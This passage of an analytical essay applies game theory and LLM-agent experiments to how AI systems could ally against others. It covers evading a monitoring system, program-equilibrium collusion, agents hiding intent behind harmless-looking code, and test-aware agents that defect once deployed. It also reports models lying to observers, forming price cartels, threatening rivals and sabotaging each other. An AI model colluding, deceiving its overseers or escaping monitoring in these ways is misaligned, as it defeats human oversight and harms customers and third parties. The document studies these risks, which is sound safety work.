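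Economists call this the paradox of alliance formation, since real alliances do form. One way out is a prize that both allies can enjoy in full, as in the last row. For two AI systems, stopping a third from monitoring them would be such a prize, because one system's freedom from monitoring does not reduce the other's. The third system's computing time would not be, because the two allies would have to divide it.

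*On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) takes each player's strength as fixed, so allies cannot free-ride on each other's effort. Two players then ally against the third only if combining their strength raises their chance of winning more than proportionally. Suppose three players each have a strength of 1. If chances are proportional to strength, two allies beat the third two thirds of the time, then fight each other with even chances. Each has a one in three chance of the prize overall, the same as without the alliance. If chances are proportional to the square of strength, the allies win the first fight four times out of five, and each has a 40% chance overall.

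Skaperdas also finds that the weaker players tend to ally against the strongest. With strengths of 3, 4 and 5 and the same squared rule, the chances of getting the prize are:

| | A (3) | B (4) | C (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| A and B ally | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| A and C ally | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| B and C ally | 10% | 35% | 55% |

A and B each do best by choosing the other as an ally. With these same strengths, the model of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts that nobody is excluded, because in that model A would be certain to lose to B later. Here A still has a 36% chance of beating B, which is enough to make the alliance worthwhile. A weaker ally that foresees a betrayal can therefore still gain by joining, if it is likely enough to survive.

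Konrad and Kovenock, among other economists, study such successive contests in more detail. Bloch cautions that this work covers only very restricted cases. Most of it assumes that the allies will fight until one of them has everything, which would make little sense if they could easily divide the prize.

### Does power add up?

All of these models need a rule for calculating a group's strength, and adding up its members' power is only the simplest one. Two AI systems that are good at the same thing may achieve little more together than either would alone, while two with different strengths could achieve much more. For example, if one has access to a company's network and the other can write code to exploit it, neither may threaten the company without the other.

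In *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, Konishi and Pan (2021) study alliances whose members later fight over an indivisible prize. If one ally's effort is a perfect substitute for another's, no alliance forms in a contest of three players. Alliances can form if the allies' efforts are moderately complementary, meaning that each makes the other's more effective. If efforts are too complementary, meaningful alliances disappear.

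Copies of one model may find it easier to trust each other after defeating their rivals, since neither is stronger. But because they have the same skills, they gain less from combining their abilities than different models would. They could still complement each other if they had access to different systems, or if they could finish the task faster by splitting it into parts.

### Beating a target without removing it

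Expulsion is total and permanent in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, whereas hindrance is often partial and temporary. In the running example, C still gets 6 when both rivals hinder it, and recovers as soon as they stop. A weakened target can also be useful to the weaker ally, which here is A. As long as C survives, B still needs A's help against C, and A could join C if B turned on A.

Suppose A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and A and B can reduce C's power but not remove C. If they reduce it from 5 to 2, the three remain stable, because A and C together still have 5 against B's 4. Once C's power drops below 1, B is stronger than the other two combined and can expel both. A should therefore stop helping before C gets that weak. A would stop even if hindering C took no effort or resources, though an observer might mistake this for ordinary free-riding.

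Allies that expel a rival from a market or a shared computer network may gain only a few months, because the rival's developer can bring back the system it withdrew or release a better one. That makes expulsion less valuable. It also makes betraying an ally more dangerous, because the betrayer may need help when the target returns.

### Language model agents that choose their groups

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* tests how well language models form stable groups, though these groups don't act against anyone. Six agents, two for each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. In each round, one agent could leave its team to join another or work alone. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds.

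The study covers 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods of forming groups. When the agents only stated which team they preferred, 42% of episodes ended in a stable arrangement. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58%. Prompting them to compare the teams' skills, coordination costs and likely payoff per member raised it to 73%.

Much of this improvement seems to come from consistency. Agents gave the same answer to the same choice 64% of the time with the simplest prompt and 86% of the time with the most detailed one. In one episode, an agent kept joining and leaving the same team because its preferences kept changing. An alliance can therefore fail even if every member would gain from keeping it. Newer models may be more consistent than these, which date from 2024.

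Groups of agents running on the same model were sometimes more stable than mixed groups. With the detailed prompt, 81% of episodes with only Claude agents and 79% with only GPT-4 agents ended in a stable arrangement, compared with 73% for the mixed population. The mixed population answered more questions correctly, which fits the idea that different skills make an alliance more useful.

The study scores a team by its best member in each of three skills, not by its members' combined power, and subtracts a cost that grows with the size of the team. With the reported skills and costs, every agent should prefer to work alone. The stronger GPT-4 agent, for example, is worth 0.57 by itself but would get only 0.19 in its best pair. Some agents formed teams anyway. The experimenters judged stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73% figure shows how often the agents were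 content with their teams, not how often the teams were in their interest.

The study does not model harm to outsiders because it uses a hedonic game, in which an agent's payoff depends only on its own group. Two agents therefore cannot gain by teaming up just to hold back a third. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, a player gets nothing if the others expel it.

The agents also had no reason to fear their teammates, since no team could expel a member and keep its share. The results therefore don't show whether a weaker agent would foresee a betrayal. A direct test could give four agents powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, let any group with a majority of the power expel the rest, and see whether the three weaker agents unite to expel the strongest and then expel no one else.

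## Cooperation through readable commitments and similar reasoning

Repeated dealings hold an alliance together because a defector loses out later. Two AI systems that deal with each other only once could still cooperate if each could predict fairly well what the other would do. This is more plausible for software than for people, because one program can read another's code before acting, and two copies of a program tend to make the same choice.

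### Programs that read each other

In the example with a cost of 8, each ally gets 34 if both hinder C and 30 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 28 and its partner gets 36. Now suppose the developers of A and B each submit a program to make this choice, and each program can read the other before choosing.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the old idea in computer science that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Applied here, its solution to the prisoner's dilemma is a program that hinders C if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise leaves C alone. The table compares this matching program with two simpler ones, with A's payoff first.

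| | B matches | B never hinders | B always hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A matches** | 34, 34 | 30, 30 | 36, 28 |
| **A never hinders** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 36, 28 |
| **A always hinders** | 28, 36 | 28, 36 | 34, 34 |

If both developers submit the matching program, neither gains by switching to another. To get 36, A would need B to hinder C alone, and B's program never does that for a partner with different code. A can get at most 30 by switching. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if A and B meet only once. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

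It also remains an equilibrium for both developers to submit programs that never hinder C. But the matching program does at least as well as the other two against every program in the table, so a developer risks little by submitting it.

All of this assumes that the submitted programs are the ones that run. The alliance may need an outsider, such as the operator of a shared computer, to guarantee this, even though it needs no court to punish defectors.

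### From identical code to proofs

The matching program is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program would defect against a copy of itself with one extra comment in the code, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that AI systems with different jobs may need very different code.

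*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes FairBot, a program that responds to what its partner will do instead of how its partner's code is written. FairBot cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose A and B both run FairBot, and cooperating means hindering C. They will always both hinder C, even though the rule might seem to allow them both to defect instead.

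- The code shows that A hinders C if there is a proof that B will, and that B hinders C if there is a proof that A will.
- A proof of P would prove both of these things. So if P is provable, both programs hinder C, and P is true.
- Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. So P is provable, both programs find a proof, and both hinder C.

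The two programs can be written in different programming languages. As long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, FairBot also never hinders C unless the other program does too.

FairBot cooperates even with a partner that would hinder C no matter what, so it gets 34 when it could get 36. Barasz and colleagues therefore describe PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the paper, has claimed that advanced AI systems would cooperate by modelling each other.

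Real programs can only search for proofs up to some length. Cooperation survives this limit if it is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms this with computer-checked proofs. It derives the programs' behavior mathematically, because running the searches would take far too much computation.

They also show what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping the two actions turns each program into the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. The first program never cooperates when the other defects, so it must defect while the second cooperates. In the example, the ally using the second program would get 28 and its partner 36.

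A simpler approach is to run the partner's program and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so the version that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe cooperates 1% of the time without simulating its partner. The chain of simulations therefore ends after about 100 levels on average. This would take a lot of computation if each level meant running a large AI model. Against this program, an ally that never hindered C would average 30.06, so it does better by cooperating, which earns 34.

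This version does not generally work with three or more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extend the approach and show that the extended version can support the full range of cooperative outcomes if the programs share a source of random numbers, but not otherwise.

### Commitments without code

A player can also make this kind of commitment without a computer program, by choosing a representative whose behaviour is known. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know one another's types, so both spouses do well to hire a flexible one. A developer could similarly commit itself by choosing an AI model known to cooperate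 only with certain others.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting a commitment depend on the text of the other commitment, but not on the resulting action. They prove that in any two-player game, such commitments can support the same range of payoffs that the folk theorem allows for patient players in a repeated game. Each player remains free not to commit.

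Some of these outcomes require the players to take turns, which is impossible if they meet only once. Suppose one act were enough to stop C, so A and B wanted only one of them to act. Kalai and colleagues solve such problems with a lottery that neither player can rig. For example, A and B could each pick 0 or 1 at random, and A acts if the numbers match, while B acts if they don't. As long as one of them picks fairly, each has a 50% chance of having to act.

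### When the target can commit too

Tennenholtz proves a similar result for any number of players. If C can also read its rivals' programs and submit its own, an alliance against C can be a program equilibrium, but so can a truce among all three.

This result covers only one player switching at a time, but A and B could abandon a truce together. C needs a threat to deter them. Suppose C can also give up 8 to make one rival lose 12 and the other gain 6, and that C publishes a program that will attack A if A and B attack C. If they attack anyway, A gets 22, B gets 40 and C gets 4. A would rather keep the truce and get 30.

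Retaliating leaves C with 4 instead of 6, so A would have reason to doubt the threat if C's program did not commit C to carrying it out. C also has to name its victim in advance. If C picked A or B at random, each would average 31, and both would attack.

Readable commitments can also help the attackers. B could submit a program that gives A 9 for joining the attack, which would leave A and B with 31 each. C could save the truce by giving A and B a little over 2 between them, because A and B could not then both gain by attacking. But this works only if C is the only possible target. If any two of the three could turn on the third, a truce would have to give every pair at least 62. That would require 93 in total, and the three have only 90.

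Not every game has this problem. Barasz and colleagues mention work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on many-player prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation can be safe even from groups that defect together.

### Whether allies can check a commitment

Today's AI systems are much harder to read than the programs in these models. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can reliably work out from them what it will do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, add that for two networks to read each other, at least one must take in a network as large as itself, whereas successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs. They knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to do this.

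Comparing weights would not be enough, because two agents running on the same model can behave differently if their instructions, tools or memories differ. An agent could instead hand the decision to a short program that its partner can read, but the partner would need some assurance that the agent won't also act outside that program.

A developer could also disclose one system and deploy another. Suppose A discloses the matching program but runs one that leaves C alone, and there is a probability d that B notices this before acting. A gets 30 if B notices and 36 if it doesn't, for an average of 36 − 6d. A gets 34 if it runs the program it disclosed, so it has no reason to cheat if d is at least 1/3. B's inspection can therefore be imperfect, as long as it happens before B acts.

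Commitments achieve nothing if a player's partner has no chance of noticing a breach. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its partner, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. They apply this to testing, where an agent that can tell when it is being tested can pass every test and still defect in real situations.

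Duclaux and colleagues also simulated a prisoner's dilemma with eight simple programs that had only partial information about which program they were facing. Programs that earned more became more common over time. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80%, cooperation appeared suddenly:

- If the available information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection.
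- At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they had complete information. Programs that required 50% confidence cooperated when information removed 7% of the uncertainty, if it came from the programs' code, or 14%, if it came from their behaviour. These figures would change with a different set of programs. More generally, a small increase in what agents know about one another could make collusion possible.

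### Reasoning from similarity

Two copies of one AI system may be able to cooperate without reading each other's commitments. If A is deciding whether to hinder C, and B is a copy of A in the same position, B will probably make the same decision. Barasz and colleagues quote a comparison with two good students who get the same answer to the same sum.

Let ρ be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is.

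- If A hinders C, it gets 34 when B does too and 28 when B doesn't, which averages 28 + 6ρ.
- If A leaves C alone, it gets 30 when B does too and 36 when B doesn't, which averages 36 − 6ρ.

Hindering C is at least as good for A if

28 + 6ρ ≥ 36 − 6ρ, or ρ ≥ 2/3

For other costs c between 6 and 12, ρ has to be at least c/12, which is 0.58 at c = 7 and 0.92 at c = 11.

Counting how often two agents agree can easily overestimate ρ. If A and B each hinder C 10% of the time, independently of each other, they make the same choice 82% of the time, even though A's choice is no evidence about B's. The relevant quantity is how much more likely B is to hinder C when A does than when A doesn't. At c = 8, that difference has to be at least 1/3.

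Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They hold that A should consider only what its choice causes, and A's choice doesn't affect B's. If B hinders C with some fixed probability q, A gets 28 + 6q by hindering C and 30 + 6q by leaving it alone, so leaving it alone is better by 2 whatever q is. Evidential decision theorists reply that A should consider what its choice indicates about B's, and that agents who reason this way tend to get 34 when they meet their copies, while causal reasoners get 30.

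Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether causal or evidential reasoning is right, without settling it. To predict what AI systems will do, it matters more which kind their training produces. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that one common type of learning program behaves more like a causal reasoner, while some other learning methods lead to evidential behaviour. They consider it an open problem how to build learning agents that cooperate with near-copies in realistic settings.

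### Similarity that the agents can see

The causal objection no longer applies if agents can observe how similar they are before they act. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, two developers each choose a policy for their agent, and each agent then sees a single number that measures how different the policies are, possibly with some random error. A developer that chooses a less cooperative policy makes the agents less similar, which causes the other agent to cooperate less.

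In one version, each developer chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it sees is at most that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If A's developer lowers its threshold to 0.9, A hinders C only 80% of the time. But the gap of 0.1 also makes the agents look less alike, so B hinders C only 90% of the time, and A's average payoff falls from 34 to 33.8. Cooperation is an equilibrium in this version of the example only if hindering C costs 9 or less.

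Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, this single number can support the same range of outcomes as full access to each other's code. It may also make it easier to choose an equilibrium. If the game is symmetric and some further conditions hold, the best equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs.

They then trained neural networks to play a more complex prisoner's dilemma in which each network could see such a number. Networks that started from random weights learned to defect in essentially all of 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against its own copy and against random opponents. These networks cooperated almost fully at first, but lost some of this similarity-based cooperation when they trained against each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and payoffs were on average a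 little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

### Language models that write and read programs

Language models may be able to judge code that is too complex for formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of each other's programs. If an ally predicted its partner's choice correctly two thirds of the time and copied the predicted choice, it would be reliable enough to sustain cooperation at c = 8, by the same arithmetic as for ρ.

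Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Newer models probably do better. But nobody had written these programs to deceive a reader, and the models did not have to predict a program that was also reading theirs.

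In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and the agents could rewrite their programs between matches after seeing the opponent's previous program. The programs could also read each other's current code during a match, but they did so much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules similar to tit-for-tat. This suggests that agents that meet repeatedly may find it easier to rely on past behaviour than on code.

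Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed some agents to deceive their opponents when useful. In a coin-collecting game, one such agent planned to hide a routine for predicting its opponent's moves behind harmless-looking function names. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents overall, but an ally that relies on reading code would have to watch for such tricks.

They also told pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The agents wrote their code separately, and their programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. This shows that language models can write programs that cooperate without identical code. The result is weak evidence that the programs cooperated because they were similar, since each game lasted 20 rounds and the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and using tit-for-tat when in doubt.

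All of these games had two players. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave it to future work to test whether two agents would use readable programs to team up against a third.

### Similar agents that defect together

Similarity can also make agents fail together. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment, all the agents defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to how little agents vary when they share a model and have similar information. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch.

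Such agents may have a ρ close to 1, far above the 2/3 that the example requires. But a high ρ leads to cooperation only if the agents take it into account. If each ignores it and concludes that defecting is better for it, a high ρ makes it more likely that they all defect. Anthropic does not report how often this happened or how the agents reasoned, so the result does not rule out that other models, or the same models with different instructions, would reason from similarity.

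Duclaux and colleagues mention a possible counterexample from the OpenAI incident that involved Hugging Face, in which some agents reportedly ended their own runs to obtain information for others. This looks like cooperation at a personal loss, but the agents were working towards a shared goal, so each may simply have valued the others' success.

The ρ calculation also assumes that A and B both gain from hindering C. Copies whose users want different things may not share that interest, as with the three Claude copies that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's coding experiment.

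It also matters whether the target is a copy. Suppose A, B and C are all copies, and each must decide whether to join an attack before it knows which of them will be the victim. If they all decide to attack, two of them get 34 and the third gets 6, an average of 24.7. If they all decide against it, each gets 30. Copies that reason from similarity would therefore not attack one another, but the same reasoning could lead two of them to attack a system unlike them.

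## Experiments in which AI agents ally against other agents

Most pricing experiments use simulated customers as the victims of collusion, but some other experiments use AI agents. These experiments show fairly clearly that language models will join alliances against other agents. They provide much less evidence about whether such alliances last, because the experimenters did not force an ally to defect and watch how its partner responded.

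### Offering two players a secret advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz had four agents play against one another and offered one of them a secret tool to share with another player. The tool was either a private channel or a hint, meaning advice on how to play that only the two allies would see. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it named a partner, which received its own invitation. The tool worked only if both agreed, and neither lost anything by refusing.

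The experimenters therefore suggested the alliance themselves and measured how often agents joined it. They made each offer 500 times to each of four small models and 100 times to each of eight larger ones. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B refused every time.

The agents' instructions to maximise their survival and points explain some of this willingness. Without those instructions, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time instead of 100%, though it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. The other eight models that had accepted before still accepted almost everything.

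Many alliances failed because the chosen partner refused. GPT-4.1 invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% of the hint offers it accepted, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95%. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. With the channel, these rates were 30% and 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always invited GPT-4.1 to share the hint, and 97% of its hint offers led to an alliance.

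One model that refuses can thus block most of the alliances that other models propose. But each offer was independent, so the agents had no chance to learn that Claude refuses and invite another agent instead.

### Refusals that depend on the wording

A neutral version of the offer still described the tool as private and exclusive, but did not call it unfair or mention fighting or eliminating other players. The table shows how often the two models that had refused, and four newer ones, accepted each version.

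| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hint, "unfair" | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When a neutrally worded offer described two ordinary tools that were open to all players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted one 37% of the time and never accepted the other, so neutral wording alone did not guarantee acceptance. It also refused tools that the offer described as fair, which suggests that unfairness was not the only reason for its earlier refusals. Qwen2.5-72B was more selective in its refusals and accepted those fair tools every time.

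Zeng and Rudzicz point out that someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair. So a model's refusal of an openly unfair offer is weak evidence that it would stay out of a real alliance.

The newer models also behaved differently when an observer was present. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both tools whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that could not see its decision. In another test, agents that had accepted a tool had to say publicly whether they had. When the observer could not check the record, Sonnet 5 always denied accepting a secret tool. The two OpenAI models denied it in up to 47% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Denials almost disappeared when the observer could check the record.

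These agents misled an observer rather than a partner, but an ally that relies only on its partner's reports could be misled in the same way, which would make defection harder to detect.

### Pacts in a bluffing game

Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, play two games to find out what allies do with the tools. In one of them, Liar's Bar, players take turns laying cards face down and claiming that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of a simulated revolver with one bullet in six chambers. Play continues until one player is left.

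The agents played 50 games in a row and received the offer at game 20. Allies with a private channel revealed their cards in about 80% of their messages to each other and promised not to challenge each other in about 74%. The allies challenged 31% of plays, down from 98%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. The other two players averaged 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 in games without the tool.

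Some of the allies' gain may have nothing to do with the alliance. A player gets 2 points for challenging a bluff or for letting an honest play pass, and loses 1 point for challenging an honest play. Suppose that 44% of plays are bluffs, which was the allies' own rate without the tool. A player that always challenges then averages

0.44 × 2 − 0.56 × 1 = 0.32 points per decision

and a player that never challenges averages 0.56 × 2 = 1.12. It also never has to pull the trigger after a failed challenge. Agents that challenged almost every play would have gained by challenging less, with or without an ally.

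An ally could also gain, at least in the short run, by breaking the pact. If it knows its partner's cards, it can tell when the partner is bluffing. Keeping the pact earns nothing on that turn, while challenging the bluff earns a guaranteed 2 points and gives the partner at least a one in six chance of elimination.

The pact also protects the allies unequally. While three or four players remain, only one ally can sit directly after the other, so at most one has a partner who lets its bluffs pass. The other gives up points without getting this protection.

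The allies' challenge rate stayed low for the rest of the 50 games, which suggests that most pacts held. But this rate combines challenges to partners with challenges to outsiders, and models this small may not have noticed that they could gain by breaking a pact. Models given the hint were also advised not to challenge their allies, so they may have kept the pact only because they were following that advice.

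Zeng and Rudzicz test only for weak collusion, so they do not check whether an ally could have gained by leaving the alliance. Calculating this exactly is generally intractable in a long game with hidden cards.

### Freezing the other players

In the other game, Cleanup, players collect apples from an orchard. They also have to clean a river, because apples stop growing if the river gets too polluted. A player can freeze a neighbour for five steps. Freezing earns no points, so it helps an ally only if it leaves more apples to collect or stops the neighbour from attacking.

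When two allies shared the hint, the other players' average score fell from 6.19 to 0.06. The allies' own average rose from 6.35 to 6.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The total for all four players fell from about 25 to 13. With the private channel, the other players' average fell from 5.54 to 0.32. The allies' average also fell, from 6.79 to 5.87, but again the change was not statistically significant.

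The allies reduced the other two agents' earnings to almost nothing and gained little or nothing themselves. One likely reason is that those two almost stopped cleaning the river, and the cleaning had helped apples grow for everyone. Hindering a rival harms the allies more if the rival also does something useful for them.

Based on these figures, an agent that cared only about its own apples would have had little reason to stay in the alliance. Zeng and Rudzicz also compare the allies' running totals with those in games without tools, and the allies' totals are higher. Whether this counts as weak collusion depends on the comparison used.

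### A private channel within a team

*Colosseum* looks for alliances inside teams that are supposed to cooperate. In its main task, agents discuss how to divide software work, then each picks one job. Two allies could gain by taking the jobs that suit them best, at the expense of their teammates and whoever needs the work done.

The study measures harm to the joint task as regret, the difference between the team's best possible score and its actual score. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The allies' advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the allies' average regret. If the outsiders fall 5 points short of their best on average and the allies fall 2 short, the advantage is 3.

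The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The pair's advantage rose with 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce. Across all models, it rose by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). A follow-up with 50 trials found a significant gain for GPT-4.1-mini, but the researchers had picked that model because it scored high in the first test.

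The channel had a clearer effect on what the agents wrote. Another language model rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the ratings rose by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Some of this talk was probably harmless. In one example, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests its partner take a different one to avoid duplicates, which would help the whole team. The pair could also exchange more messages than its teammates, so *Colosseum* cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

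The pair gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models when the researchers told it to maximise its combined reward. A simple instruction to do this gave a larger advantage than instructions that encouraged deception and manipulation. It also removes the temptation to cheat a partner, as a similar instruction did for the rings of conference reviewers.

Some of these pairs failed anyway, including agents running on Kimi-K2 that agreed to collude but then chose jobs that brought them little advantage. Letting them choose before their teammates barely helped, and they left better jobs untaken. They seem to have failed through poor coordination, not betrayal. A partner might mistake one for the other, so incompetence could end an alliance just as a false alarm does.

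Allies also got in each other's way when some were told to steer their teammates by claiming authority or presenting their own choices as a favour. In some settings, both allies went for the same attractive job, and their average regret rose to more than two and a half times its level without persuasion.

An alliance's success also depended on its members' positions. In a hospital task, alliances that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than alliances of ordinary departments. Adding up the members' general ability would not account for this advantage.

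The study's scheduling task comes closest to an alliance against a single target. Several GPT-4.1-mini agents had instructions to spread the same lie about one victim, for example that it was away all week. The other agents' belief in the lie grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. The overall schedule suffered less. This is evidence that a group can discredit one agent, but not that agents would choose to do so.

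These tasks provide little evidence about enforcement. In the software task, each agent commits to a job only once, so if an agent takes a job it had promised to leave, its ally has no later round in which to punish it.

### Cartels and threats between vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. They can gain by fixing prices, but any agent that stays in business can also gain by undercutting the agreed price.

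Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel on its own initiative. It recruited all three competitors, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Because every seller took part, the cartel harmed only customers.

Agents can also use a price agreement against another seller. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 agreeing on prices with its competitors and then raising the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. The model frequently threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price. In one message, it warned a rival that it and an ally had deeper reserves and that the rival "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom".

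This is the closest these experiments come to an alliance that uses hindrance to enforce an agreement. To carry out the threat, the two allies would have had to sell cheaply too, so each would have had a reason to leave the price war to the other. The message is also weak evidence that they would have followed through, since some pricing agents mention retaliation and then do not retaliate.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both. GPT-5.5 may have benefited from staying out, since a seller outside a price agreement can profit by charging slightly less than its members, but five runs are too few to tell.

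Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. That would have hindered another agent directly, but Fable 5 planned it alone.

### What changed when Anthropic removed some training

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the lying, cartels and threats to two kinds of training, one on business tasks and one that taught Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents. Anderson writes that this behaviour disappeared after Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

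The tests by Andon Labs support only part of that claim. In them, Opus 4.8 showed none of the lying or attempts to gain power over competitors seen in earlier Claude models. But it still joined cartels, though less often, and still threatened rivals with price wars.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the change in training. Opus 4.8 was generally worse at running the business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it kept its prices well above its competitors' even after sales stopped. An agent that keeps its prices this high may appear to be sticking to a cartel agreement when it is only pricing badly.

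The behaviour returned in a later model, Fable 5. In other business simulations, Andon Labs saw it form price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if the models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. The share of its messages that concerned coordination was more than twice as large, so the higher volume of email does not fully explain the increase in coordination.

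The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what might stop them from colluding. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it seemed to be avoiding a penalty. In one case, it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules". Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Both models often recognised that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently with real customers and competitors.

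### Truces that did not last

A later contest in the Arena put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on a busy San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) notes that the models emailed one another under pseudonyms. They therefore could not easily use any knowledge of a particular model's habits to decide whom to trust.

All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

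A rough calculation shows how tempting this was. Sol's profit per bottle fell from 65 cents to 64. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller that would otherwise get a third of them could sell three times as much until the others responded. If it had enough stock, it would earn 192 cents for every 65 it would have earned by keeping its word. Suppose that the others then cut their prices until nobody made a profit. The agreement would hold if

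δ ≥ (192 − 65) / 192 ≈ 0.66

An agent that can change its prices every few days for a year should easily be patient enough, at least until the year is nearly over. Sol may have expected the others not to notice or not to retaliate, or it may not have made any such calculation.

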